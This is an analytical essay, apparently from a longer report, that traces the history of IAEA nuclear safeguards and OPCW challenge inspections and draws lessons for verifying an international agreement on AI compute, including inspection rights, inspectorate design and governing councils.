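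Whistleblower protection has to exist before an employee decides whether to speak. It matters most for small facilities, which leave few other traces, but these also have the fewest employees who could report them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims. However, witnesses forget and retire; all the inspectors who went to South Africa, for example, have since retired, and many have died.

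The parties can develop better image classifiers, aerial surveys and methods for analysing power use later, because analysts will still be able to apply them to facilities that are running and, if someone keeps the data, to old satellite images and electricity records. The parties can also settle the exact limit on cluster size later, provided that the first declaration includes clusters below the initial limit. Otherwise, if they lowered the limit, inspectors would have to start a new inventory of the smaller clusters years after the best evidence had disappeared.

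## Nuclear safeguards before and after 1991

For about twenty years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the standard safeguards agreement mainly to check material that governments had declared. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the agency began to look for undeclared material under agreements whose wording had not changed. Its inspectors worked under the same standard agreement when they looked for missing uranium in South Africa. For a compute agreement, it matters whether the agency's own routines or governments' preferences had kept it from looking earlier.

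### One facility at a time

Under its founding Statute of 1957, the IAEA was required to spread civilian nuclear technology and ensure that its help did not serve military ends. The Statute gives inspectors broad access to places, people and data, but only for projects the agency supports or governments ask it to safeguard. Early agreements therefore covered particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another.

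The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote its first safeguards procedures in 1961, for small reactors, and replaced them in 1965 with a fuller set, INFCIRC/66 (information circular 66). Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, call this approach the "facility-level concept". The procedures differed by type of plant, and inspectors had to confirm that nobody was using the safeguarded items for a military purpose. Safeguarding individual facilities made sense at the time because a government that had sold a reactor mostly wanted to know what happened to that reactor and its fuel. Agreements of this kind are still in force in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

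### The model agreement

The treaty, signed in 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 1970 and 1971, a committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors, open to every member state, negotiated a model for the required agreements, INFCIRC/153. Agreements that follow this model are called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries worried that foreign inspectors would learn their manufacturing secrets. They also disliked having to accept a burden that competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would escape. The negotiators responded by confining routine inspections to "strategic points", places in a plant where measurements together give enough information to track the nuclear material. At a fuel factory, these might be the store where uranium arrives, the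 scales between two stages of production and the dock where finished fuel leaves. Inspectors could track the material from these points without studying the production process between them.

At these points inspectors check a balance for each part of a plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

For example, if a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 509 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors then have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. But the balance doesn't count uranium that never enters the plant, so it could be perfect in a country with a second, secret plant.

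The model agreement also ties the amount of inspection to the amount of declared material. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the usual ceiling on routine inspection, in person-days a year, is

30 × √E,

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in a weighted unit that counts a kilogram of plutonium as one. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium could therefore receive up to 900 person-days. A reactor adds one-sixth of a person-year to the country's total, however suspicious the agency might be of that country. The formula sent inspectors to states with large declared industries, such as Japan and West Germany, and a country that declared only a few research reactors could expect very few visits.

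Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, had been inspecting civilian plants in member states since around 1960. Its five members without nuclear weapons did not want a second inspectorate repeating the work, so they delayed joining the treaty until the IAEA and Euratom had agreed on how to share it. The agreement, signed in 1973, preserved the IAEA's right to reach its own conclusions but required it to make use of Euratom's findings. Japan later obtained comparable treatment for its national system.

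### Powers that went unused

Even so, INFCIRC/153 covers more than declared material. It gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material the agreement covers. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on safeguards at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that one government proposed confining inspection to "the material reported upon by the state concerned" and that the drafting committee explicitly rejected this.

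The agreement also provides for special inspections. If the agency considers the information from a state and from routine visits inadequate, it can ask for access to further locations. This access requires the state's consent, but if the Board decides that it is essential and urgent, the state must provide it without delay, even if the dispute has gone to arbitration.

For two decades the agency hardly used these powers. Inspectors looked for undeclared production at declared sites, especially research reactors, but did not check for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. Rockwood describes this limit as a matter of practice, which over time led to an "ill-founded belief" that the law allowed nothing more.

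Bytchkov and Carlson show how the belief could take hold. The model agreement contains a technical objective, the timely detection of a diversion of nuclear material, and staff came to treat this as the purpose of the whole agreement. Their working rule was that an inspector should be able to detect the removal of one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, from a declared facility. Staff wrote an inspection approach for each type of facility and compiled the activities in the Safeguards Criteria. An inspector's expertise consisted largely of knowing these criteria. The 1991–95 edition drew on experience up to 1990, so the agency had just finished codifying its approach when Iraq exposed the gap.

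### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. About twice a year, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and checked the reactor fuel. After the Gulf War, in April 1991, the UN Security Council put the IAEA in charge of verifying the removal of Iraq's nuclear weapons capability, with far wider access than any safeguards agreement provides. Inspectors then found several secret attempts to enrich uranium, including one that used large electromagnets, a method the United States had given up after the Second World War. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings outside the inspectors' usual route.

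The accounting had mostly worked as intended, since the declared reactor fuel was still there. It was not flawless even at declared sites, where Iraqi scientists had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. But most of the programme used undeclared material and buildings.

The Board reacted quickly, reaffirming the right to special inspections in February 1992. Romania's new government invited one that year, after reporting that the former communist regime had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board passed the case to the Security Council for information only.

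North Korea was the first contested case. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing less than 100 grams. The agency's analysis of samples indicated several separations. Satellite images from the United States showed two sites that might have held waste from this work, and in February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. The Board declared access "essential and urgent", and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plants but postponed the disputed inspection, which never took place.

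The agency had detected a false declaration by North Korea but could not enforce access, and special inspections became associated with confrontation. Syria later refused access to sites possibly connected with a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. The agency did not request a special inspection before its Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. If inspectors had regularly used special inspections for minor questions, requesting one might have seemed less like an accusation. This is speculation, though, and North Korea had a strong reason to refuse either way.

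### Programme 93+2

In December 1993 the Board launched a reform programme known as 93+2, after its starting year and two-year mandate. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* traces the programme from the earlier expert advice to the resulting legal text. The agency's staff put proposals that existing agreements already allowed into Part 1 and those that needed new legal authority into Part 2.

The most important change in Part 1 was that the agency would assess all the information about a state together, instead of assessing each facility separately as it had before. Part 1 also made environmental sampling a regular tool. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles that show what kind of nuclear work was done there. In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to carry out Part 1, which allowed the staff to start.

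Part 2 took almost two more years. A committee of member states negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. Mayhew attributes the success to the shock of Iraq and North Korea, constant consultation, and an effort to keep the discussion technical. Making the protocol voluntary also helped. Some governments had wanted it to be compulsory, but insisting on that could have prevented its approval.

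| Change | Route | Adopted | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier information on the design of facilities | Board decision | February 1992 | States with comprehensive agreements, once they update their detailed arrangements |
| Reports on nuclear exports, imports and production | Voluntary scheme | February 1993 | States that choose to report |
| Assessment of each state as a whole | Existing agreements | June 1995 | States with comprehensive agreements |
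| Wider information and access | Additional Protocol | May 1997 | States that bring a protocol into force |
| Fewer routine inspections where the agency finds no sign of undeclared activity | Framework noted by the Board | 2002 | States with a protocol and a favourable finding |

The protocol gives the agency information about activities that may involve no nuclear material. According to NTI (2021), a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, states must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture and export of sensitive technology, and accept measures to verify these reports. They must also issue inspectors with multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that a government cannot delay a visit by holding up a visa.

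### Who has accepted the protocol

According to the IAEA, protocols were in force in 144 states by 30 June 2025, and 138 of these states also had comprehensive agreements. The other six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. Their protocols differ significantly from the model, according to NTI. Protocols for Guinea and Somalia entered into force in 2026, which would bring the total to at least 146.

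For a state with both instruments, the agency can reach the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. According to a 2026 statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, 75 states have this conclusion and evaluation is still under way for 63. That is fewer than half the world's states, almost thirty years after the Board approved the protocol that was meant to make the conclusion possible.

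At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many have little or no nuclear industry. Those that matter most for proliferation included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. Algeria signed a protocol in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* listed no date of entry into force at the end of 2024.

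Egypt has not accepted the protocol because it objects to more inspections while Israel remains outside the treaty. Brazil argues that the nuclear-weapon states should disarm first, and it wants to protect its enrichment technology. Brazil and Argentina have had a joint inspectorate since 1991, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has treated this arrangement as a possible alternative to the protocol. Iran applied a protocol provisionally for two periods but never ratified it. The agency cannot compel any of these governments to conclude a protocol. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the agency's General Conference as saying that doing so is "the sovereign decision of any State".

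The old text can also persist where hardly anyone defends it. States with very little nuclear material could sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most safeguards procedures. In 2005 the Board judged the original version a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. The IAEA reported that 15 states still had the original version after 2024, even though the agency no longer draws safeguards conclusions for them. Each government has to agree to the change, and some have not got round to it or see no benefit. Inspectors' skills and expensive equipment are not obstacles here.

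### The dispute over whole countries

As the agency gathered more information, it began to adapt inspections to each country. Spent reactor fuel is of less use for a weapon without a plant to separate the plutonium, so if the agency was confident that a state had no secret plant of this kind, it could inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. The staff later called the general method the "state-level concept". They consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole, work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, and plan inspections to cover those routes.

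The concept drew few serious objections until 2012, when Russia challenged it and several other states shared some of its concerns. Rockwood finds the challenge surprising, since Russia has no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. The critics feared that judgements about countries would be political and subjective. They asked what counted as relevant information, and whether the staff could adopt the method without the Board's approval.

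The worry about judgement is partly justified. Under the facility-level concept, inspectors compared a measured discrepancy with a limit. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that the newer procedures add qualitative findings from many kinds of information. Two analysts can read the same trade data or satellite image differently, so a government inspected more often than its neighbour will want to know why.

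Some critics went further and argued that the agency's duty to look for undeclared material came only from the Additional Protocol, since otherwise no protocol would have been needed. Rockwood answers that the comprehensive agreement already contained the right, and that the protocol supplies better tools for exercising it. She cites the rejected proposal of 1970–71 and Board decisions on South Africa, Romania and North Korea, all of which predate the protocol. Another argument was that the agency could follow up signs of undeclared activity but not search for them. She rejects this because inspectors are unlikely to find such signs without looking for them.

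She had been responsible for the agency's legal position, so she is not a neutral witness, but the drafting history is strong evidence for her reading. The critics' best support was that the agency had checked only declared material for twenty years. In international law, the way parties apply a treaty can count as evidence of what it means, so this practice gave later opponents an argument that the text alone would not have.

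The agency published a longer explanation in 2014, assured governments that the concept created no new rights or obligations, and kept using it. If the critics had prevailed, a state without a protocol could have blocked inquiries into any material it had not declared.

### Routine or reluctance

Governments may have got the inspections they wanted. That would explain why industrial states deliberately negotiated the limits to strategic points and the inspection ceilings. After Iraq, once enough governments wanted more, the Board reaffirmed special inspections within a year, which suggests that past investments were not preventing change. Some states have also declined the protocol despite having decades to accept it, which further supports this explanation.

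But reluctance does not explain everything. The committee did not accept the proposal to limit inspectors to declared material. Mayhew also reports that delegates to the treaty's 1990 review conference drafted recommendations for strengthening safeguards before anyone knew about Iraq, though these were never formally adopted. At least some governments, then, wanted stronger safeguards than they had. The agency's staff also believed they lacked powers they in fact had, which suggests that their routines had narrowed what they thought possible.

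The three-question test gives a mixed result. The agency could legally have looked beyond declared sites from the beginning. It is less clear whether this was politically feasible, and some of the technical means were missing, since commercial satellite images were unavailable and environmental sampling was not yet a routine safeguards tool. Use did make switching harder. The Safeguards Criteria, the training and the agency's annual conclusions were all designed around individual facilities, and Bytchkov and Carlson date the replacement of the Criteria to the years after 2000, long after the Board had changed its position. The practice did not clearly outlast the interests behind it. Germany and Japan, which had pressed for limits in 1970, both brought protocols into force, and practice in those countries changed. Routine therefore probably delayed the reform by some years, but reluctance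 explains more of the original limits and most of the remaining gaps.

Euratom is a better example of lock-in. The IAEA could in principle have become the only inspectorate for civilian plants in Europe, but Euratom's existing staff, records and legal powers over companies made that unattractive. Each country without nuclear weapons that later joined the European Union moved from its own agreement with the IAEA to the shared one, so replacing the arrangement would now disrupt many more countries than in 1973. The two agencies have since reduced their duplication, but both still inspect. The third question is hard to settle even in this case, because European governments may still prefer their own inspectors.

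In Solingen and Wan's account of the non-proliferation regime, change comes at critical junctures that follow a shock. After India, which was outside the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974, the agency's inspections spread to many more facilities. The agency gained new powers after Iraq and the end of the Cold War. The 2000s brought at least as many shocks, including North Korea's exit from the treaty and the discovery of a secret enrichment programme in Iran, but the agency made only operational adjustments. An advisory committee on strengthening safeguards, set up in 2005 on an American initiative, expired two years later without agreeing on any measure. Governments that wanted stricter rules turned to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Security Council instead. Solingen and Wan conclude that new junctures and learning can change even a heavily path-dependent institution. But the 2000s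 show that a shock may not be enough, so it would be risky to adopt a weak compute agreement and expect governments to strengthen it after the first scandal.

Much of the change after 1991 was layering. The protocol supplements the comprehensive agreement, and Bytchkov and Carlson observe that an inspector in 2024 had to understand the facility-level concept and the two that followed it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, the traditional means of watching declared material. It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can help it look beyond declared sites. Part 1 of the reform is closer to conversion, since the staff used existing rights of access and existing wording for a task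 they had previously neglected.

### What carries over to compute

A compute inspectorate would probably face the same pressure to focus on declared sites. Its first staff would spend their time checking chip registers and power meters, and its early successes would be registers that matched. If its budget grew with the number of declared chips, most inspectors would go to the country that disclosed the most. The search for undeclared compute would need its own staff and budget from the first year, before the inspectorate settled into only checking declarations.

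National bodies could also play the role that Euratom played in Europe. If American and Chinese agencies were already inspecting data centres when negotiations began, each government would want the international inspectorate to rely on its own agency's findings. Relying on them would save money and protect secrets, but the arrangement would be hard to undo.

The safeguards reforms of the 1990s might be harder to repeat for AI compute. They depended heavily on environmental sampling, which can reveal secret nuclear work long afterwards because nuclear processes leave particles behind. Training a model leaves no comparable physical trace, and an operator can erase the logs. The parties to a compute agreement would also have much less time to discover its flaws. INFCIRC/153 was in use for about twenty years before Iraq exposed the gap, while better algorithms could weaken a fixed compute ceiling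 within a few years.

Comprehensive safeguards also apply to states that gave up nuclear weapons, whereas the MIRI draft would open the two leading AI powers to each other's inspectors. Improving verification would need the consent of two governments instead of well over a hundred, but either could block it. Under nuclear safeguards, Russia objected to the state-level concept in 2012 but could not veto it.

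In the conference paper *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, considering technical difficulty, the institutions required, political support and the time needed. She most wants to borrow the agency's practice of comparing what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with information from other sources. She gave her three worked examples very different ratings.

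| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public collection of company announcements, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting scheme | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and audits | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

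The IAEA's database automatically gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. Krawec argues that independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. The ratings are one author's judgement of what could be set up soon, not of how likely a tool would be to expose a violation. A secret data centre may leave little trace in public sources, and a developer hiding a training run would not report it voluntarily. The inventory gets a low rating mainly because no institution has the power to demand one.

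Nuclear safeguards began with inventories, and the systematic use of open sources came mostly after 1991. AI verification might develop in the opposite order, with researchers looking for undeclared activity before any state has declared anything. If they kept an archive of chip shipments and construction projects, the first inspectors could use it to check states' declarations.

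## Inspection rights, inspectors and governing bodies

Inspectors can use only the access that a treaty gives them, and negotiators have to agree on that access term by term. For a data centre they would have to settle

- which places inspectors may enter, for example the whole site or only the halls that hold AI chips;
- how much notice the operator gets;
- which instruments inspectors may bring, such as power meters or serial-number readers;
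- which records they may read or copy;
- whom they may interview, and who else may be in the room;
- what the state may refuse, and what happens if it does.

One weak term on inspection rights can make several strong ones much less effective. For example, the right to enter every data hall does little good if the operator gets a week's notice in which to clear the halls.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Inspectors could read a developer's training data under supervision, with their access logged, but could not take data or storage devices off the site. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, and a researcher's own government could oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. A researcher would probably not report that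 government's violations with one of its officials listening, so the draft's anonymous reporting channels would matter more than the interviews.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments resist wider access partly because inspectors see more than they came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might secretly build a forbidden weapon while another monitors it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat when

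[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a failed round, S is the benefit that a cheater loses when the agreement collapses, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to expose at least 11 per cent of failed rounds if cheating succeeds 10 per cent of the time, 38 per cent if it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent if it succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

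The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how access that was sufficient when a compute agreement was signed could become insufficient even if everybody obeyed the rules. Better training algorithms would raise λ, because a secret project would need less time or fewer chips.

There is also a limit to how much access the inspected state can safely allow. Inspectors may learn its weak points, and if they learn enough, their government gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum access needed to deter cheating does not exceed this limit. In the model, a deal would always be possible without the limit, however strong the temptation to cheat.

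Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships because spies could see them under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

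After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and Special Security Office sites. The office had concealed weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had reportedly placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Similarly, if a government closed part of a data centre to inspectors, they could not tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or an unrelated military project.

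The trade-off can also ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own plants on those terms. In the second round of talks they proposed permanent inspection of a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' objections protected waste and incompetence more than military strength. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

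Coe and Vaynman count this as a severe trade-off that became mild. But the change was only partly technical. Mostly, the Soviet leaders changed their opinion of existing secrets. This makes the theory harder to test, because one can explain almost any failed negotiation by saying that the parties thought the trade-off severe. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because the trade-off rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them. That seems too strong, since some opponents would reject an agreement whatever the inspections revealed.

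### How doubt can feed on itself

Data centres mix civilian and military work, which makes the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how such mixing affects cooperation between states. It contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this comparison to AI and places large clusters of chips between the two, because they are visible but the same cluster may serve customers, scientists and intelligence analysts.

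Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs and monitor them, without a ceiling on their size. He expects a feedback loop in four steps:

1. A government fears that monitoring will reveal secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that it complies.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
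4. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of espionage.

Better software for detecting violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. A record of when chips were out of service, for example, might reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected government also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data the inspectorate has stored.

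Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants independent teams to test proposed ways of cheating under assumptions that both sides have accepted, and to publish how certain their results are. Opponents of the agreement could then no longer treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. Finally, he wants the two countries to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it, and he concedes that nobody has shown that filterability is possible against a hostile state.

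The loop is plausible, but there is no AI agreement to test it on. The opposite happened in the INF talks, where American demands for access fell between the first and second rounds. Reciprocity may explain the difference. The United States had to accept in Utah whatever it demanded in Russia, but Iraq had no right to inspect the United States, so reciprocity did not restrain American demands on Iraq. If so, the loop would be weaker when the United States and China inspect each other than when they inspect a third country's data centres.

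Daley's point about timing matters for lock-in. If a government has promised its military and legislature that foreign inspectors will never see certain buildings, it would find that promise politically hard to retract, even if a better filter later made the visit harmless.

### Three kinds of inspector

Under the INF Treaty, the parties inspected each other. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. Each government could trust its own staff. But under this model, inspections depend on relations between the two governments. Russia halted inspections under New START, the later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. President Putin gave Western support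 for Ukraine as the main reason. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

A treaty can instead create its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about a hundred inspectors. Governments find it harder to dismiss such a body's findings as enemy propaganda. In principle, an inspectorate could also remove the transparency-security trade-off by seeing everything and disclosing only whether the inspected state complies. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides believe the body is impartial and free of spies, and the Iraq inspections gave governments reason to doubt that.

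The MIRI draft lacks this advantage because its technical body would pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two powers would probably insist on seeing the evidence themselves, but other states would have to assume that whatever inspectors learned at their data centres would reach both governments.

The third model is delegation to an existing body, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the IAEA. Delegation saves time, but the parties also take on the routines of an organisation built for something else. It can also be politically useful. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

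In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared the three models using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, and bilateral treaties in 4.9 per cent. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

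These figures are correlations from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and the post that reports them gives no counts behind the percentages. Several of the 99 mechanisms come from the same treaty, so they are not all independent cases. Bilateral arms control has also consisted largely of deals between Washington and Moscow, which distrusted each other and had the staff to carry out inspections. The post's finding that every clause in the database banning interference with national technical means is in a bilateral treaty looks doubtful, because Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is open to all states. The database may have left that treaty out or coded it differently.

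The main pattern still makes sense, because 50 parties that each had to inspect all the others would need 2,450 separate inspection arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW and advise against giving the job to the IAEA. The MIRI draft falls between their categories, because many states could join but only two would supply the most powerful inspectors.

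### Challenge inspections

Inspectors make routine visits to sites that a state has declared. For any other site, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party request a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues modeled their version on this provision, but the two differ in important ways.

| Term | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | Goes ahead only if every Council member agrees |
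| Access to the site | At most 108 hours after the team reaches the country | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General picks them from a list | The requesting and inspected parties both approve the team |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another requests an inspection by sending the location and its reasons to the council and the Director-General. Stopping the inspection takes the votes of 31 of the council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, a suspected state that sits on the Council could stop an inspection alone. The United States and China, the two states most capable of a violation, could therefore never force an inspection on each other. They could force one on any other state if they both agreed.

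The MIRI timetable suits computing better than the chemical convention's deadline does. Chemical agents can leave traces for weeks, but 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.9 days. Under the convention's deadline, an operator could finish the run and delete the logs before inspectors entered. Both systems let inspectors watch the exits while they wait, but this does little to stop an operator from sending a finished model out over a network.

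Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, meaning limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The convention lets the host cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there. In a data centre, the host might similarly hide customers' names and answer only whether a given chip is on the register.

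Another technique is to let inspectors choose a limited number of rooms to enter. If they pick 20 out of 100 rooms at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding a violation confined to one room and a 68 per cent chance of finding at least part of one spread across five. Random selection would therefore be more useful against a large training run than against a small one.

### Why nobody has used them

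No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Syria was the most obvious target. It joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other parties suspended some of its rights. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls such a request "uncharted territory" in its subtitle. The inspectorate must still always be ready to conduct one, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

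According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states do not request challenge inspections when the violator is backed by a great power. In Syria's case that power was Russia, but Russia could not have stopped an inspection without 30 other votes, so the obstacles probably lay before and after the inspection. The accuser might have to reveal intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. If they found something, Russia could still veto a response in the UN Security Council. States could also send fact-finding missions to investigate alleged attacks, which was less confrontational. These motives are guesses, since states don't have to explain why they didn't request an inspection.

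Inspectors learned more after Syria's government changed. The OPCW (2026) reports that its staff visited a military base in January 2026 to examine undeclared items, after the new authorities provided the information needed for a safe visit. In May, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), inspectors searching with the government's support reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Syria's declaration had been incomplete for years, and the strongest inspection right in any global treaty played no direct part in exposing this. That right might have deterred violations elsewhere, but that cannot be observed.

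### Exceptions in national law

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But the 1998 US law that implements it lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

Arms-control specialists warned that other parties would claim the same exceptions, and India reportedly adopted a similar restriction on samples. This is weak evidence that the American law changed practice around the world. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no government has had occasion to refuse one. Even if no other state copies the American exceptions, they make it harder for the United States to object if another state refuses an inspection.

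National exceptions would probably be among the harder parts of a compute agreement to reverse. Every legislature would have to act, as with thresholds copied into national law, and each would want the others to give up their exceptions first. Negotiators could reduce the problem by writing permitted exceptions into the agreement and having parties exchange draft laws before it takes effect.

### Automatic triggers

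Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from a monitored data centre, such as power use that does not fit the declared work, should automatically trigger an inspection. The main benefit is that no state would have to accuse another, so a visit would carry less political weight.

False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose software checks 1,000 sites every week and wrongly flags one check in a thousand. It would produce 52 false alarms a year. If there were one real violation a year and the software always caught it, 52 out of 53 alarms would be false. Operators and inspectors might get used to the resulting visits, which would reduce hostility, but inspectors might also learn to expect an innocent explanation.

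Automatic triggers also need data, and a secret data centre would not send the inspectorate any. Similarly, the bombs stored in Syria would not have set off any sensor. Triggers could therefore replace accusations at declared sites but not at undeclared ones, where challenge inspections matter most.

The political dispute would shift to how large a discrepancy should trigger a response, much as the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of yearly inspections in the test-ban talks of 1963. An early threshold could also become hard to tighten, because any proposal to do so would look like an accusation against the country it would affect first. The agreement could avoid this by requiring recalibration for each new generation of chips. It could also require that an alarm lead first to a request for an explanation, and then to a visit unless a large majority of the council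 objected.

### Seats, vetoes, money and staff

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The OPCW divides the 41 seats on its council by region and reserves some in each region for the states with the most advanced chemical industries. Both systems give extra weight to powerful states without naming them. Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's Board, but their council begins with two named members, each with a veto.

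The case for vetoes is that neither power would join without one. But a veto also lets one member block updates to the rules, as Wasil and colleagues show with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls by consensus. Russia has blocked updates to the group's control lists, so other members have introduced controls outside the group. They cannot expel Russia, because the group has no expulsion procedure and some members would object. If the MIRI Council were deadlocked in this way, the United States and its allies might similarly move their real cooperation elsewhere and let the formal rules become outdated.

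The budget gives governments a less visible veto. Under the MIRI draft, Council members pay for the inspectorate, decide how to divide the cost and adopt the budget by consensus. If they cannot agree on a proposed change, it fails, but the draft does not specify whether last year's budget then continues. If the draft made it continue automatically, neither government could close the inspectorate by withholding its vote, though either could still withhold its payment.

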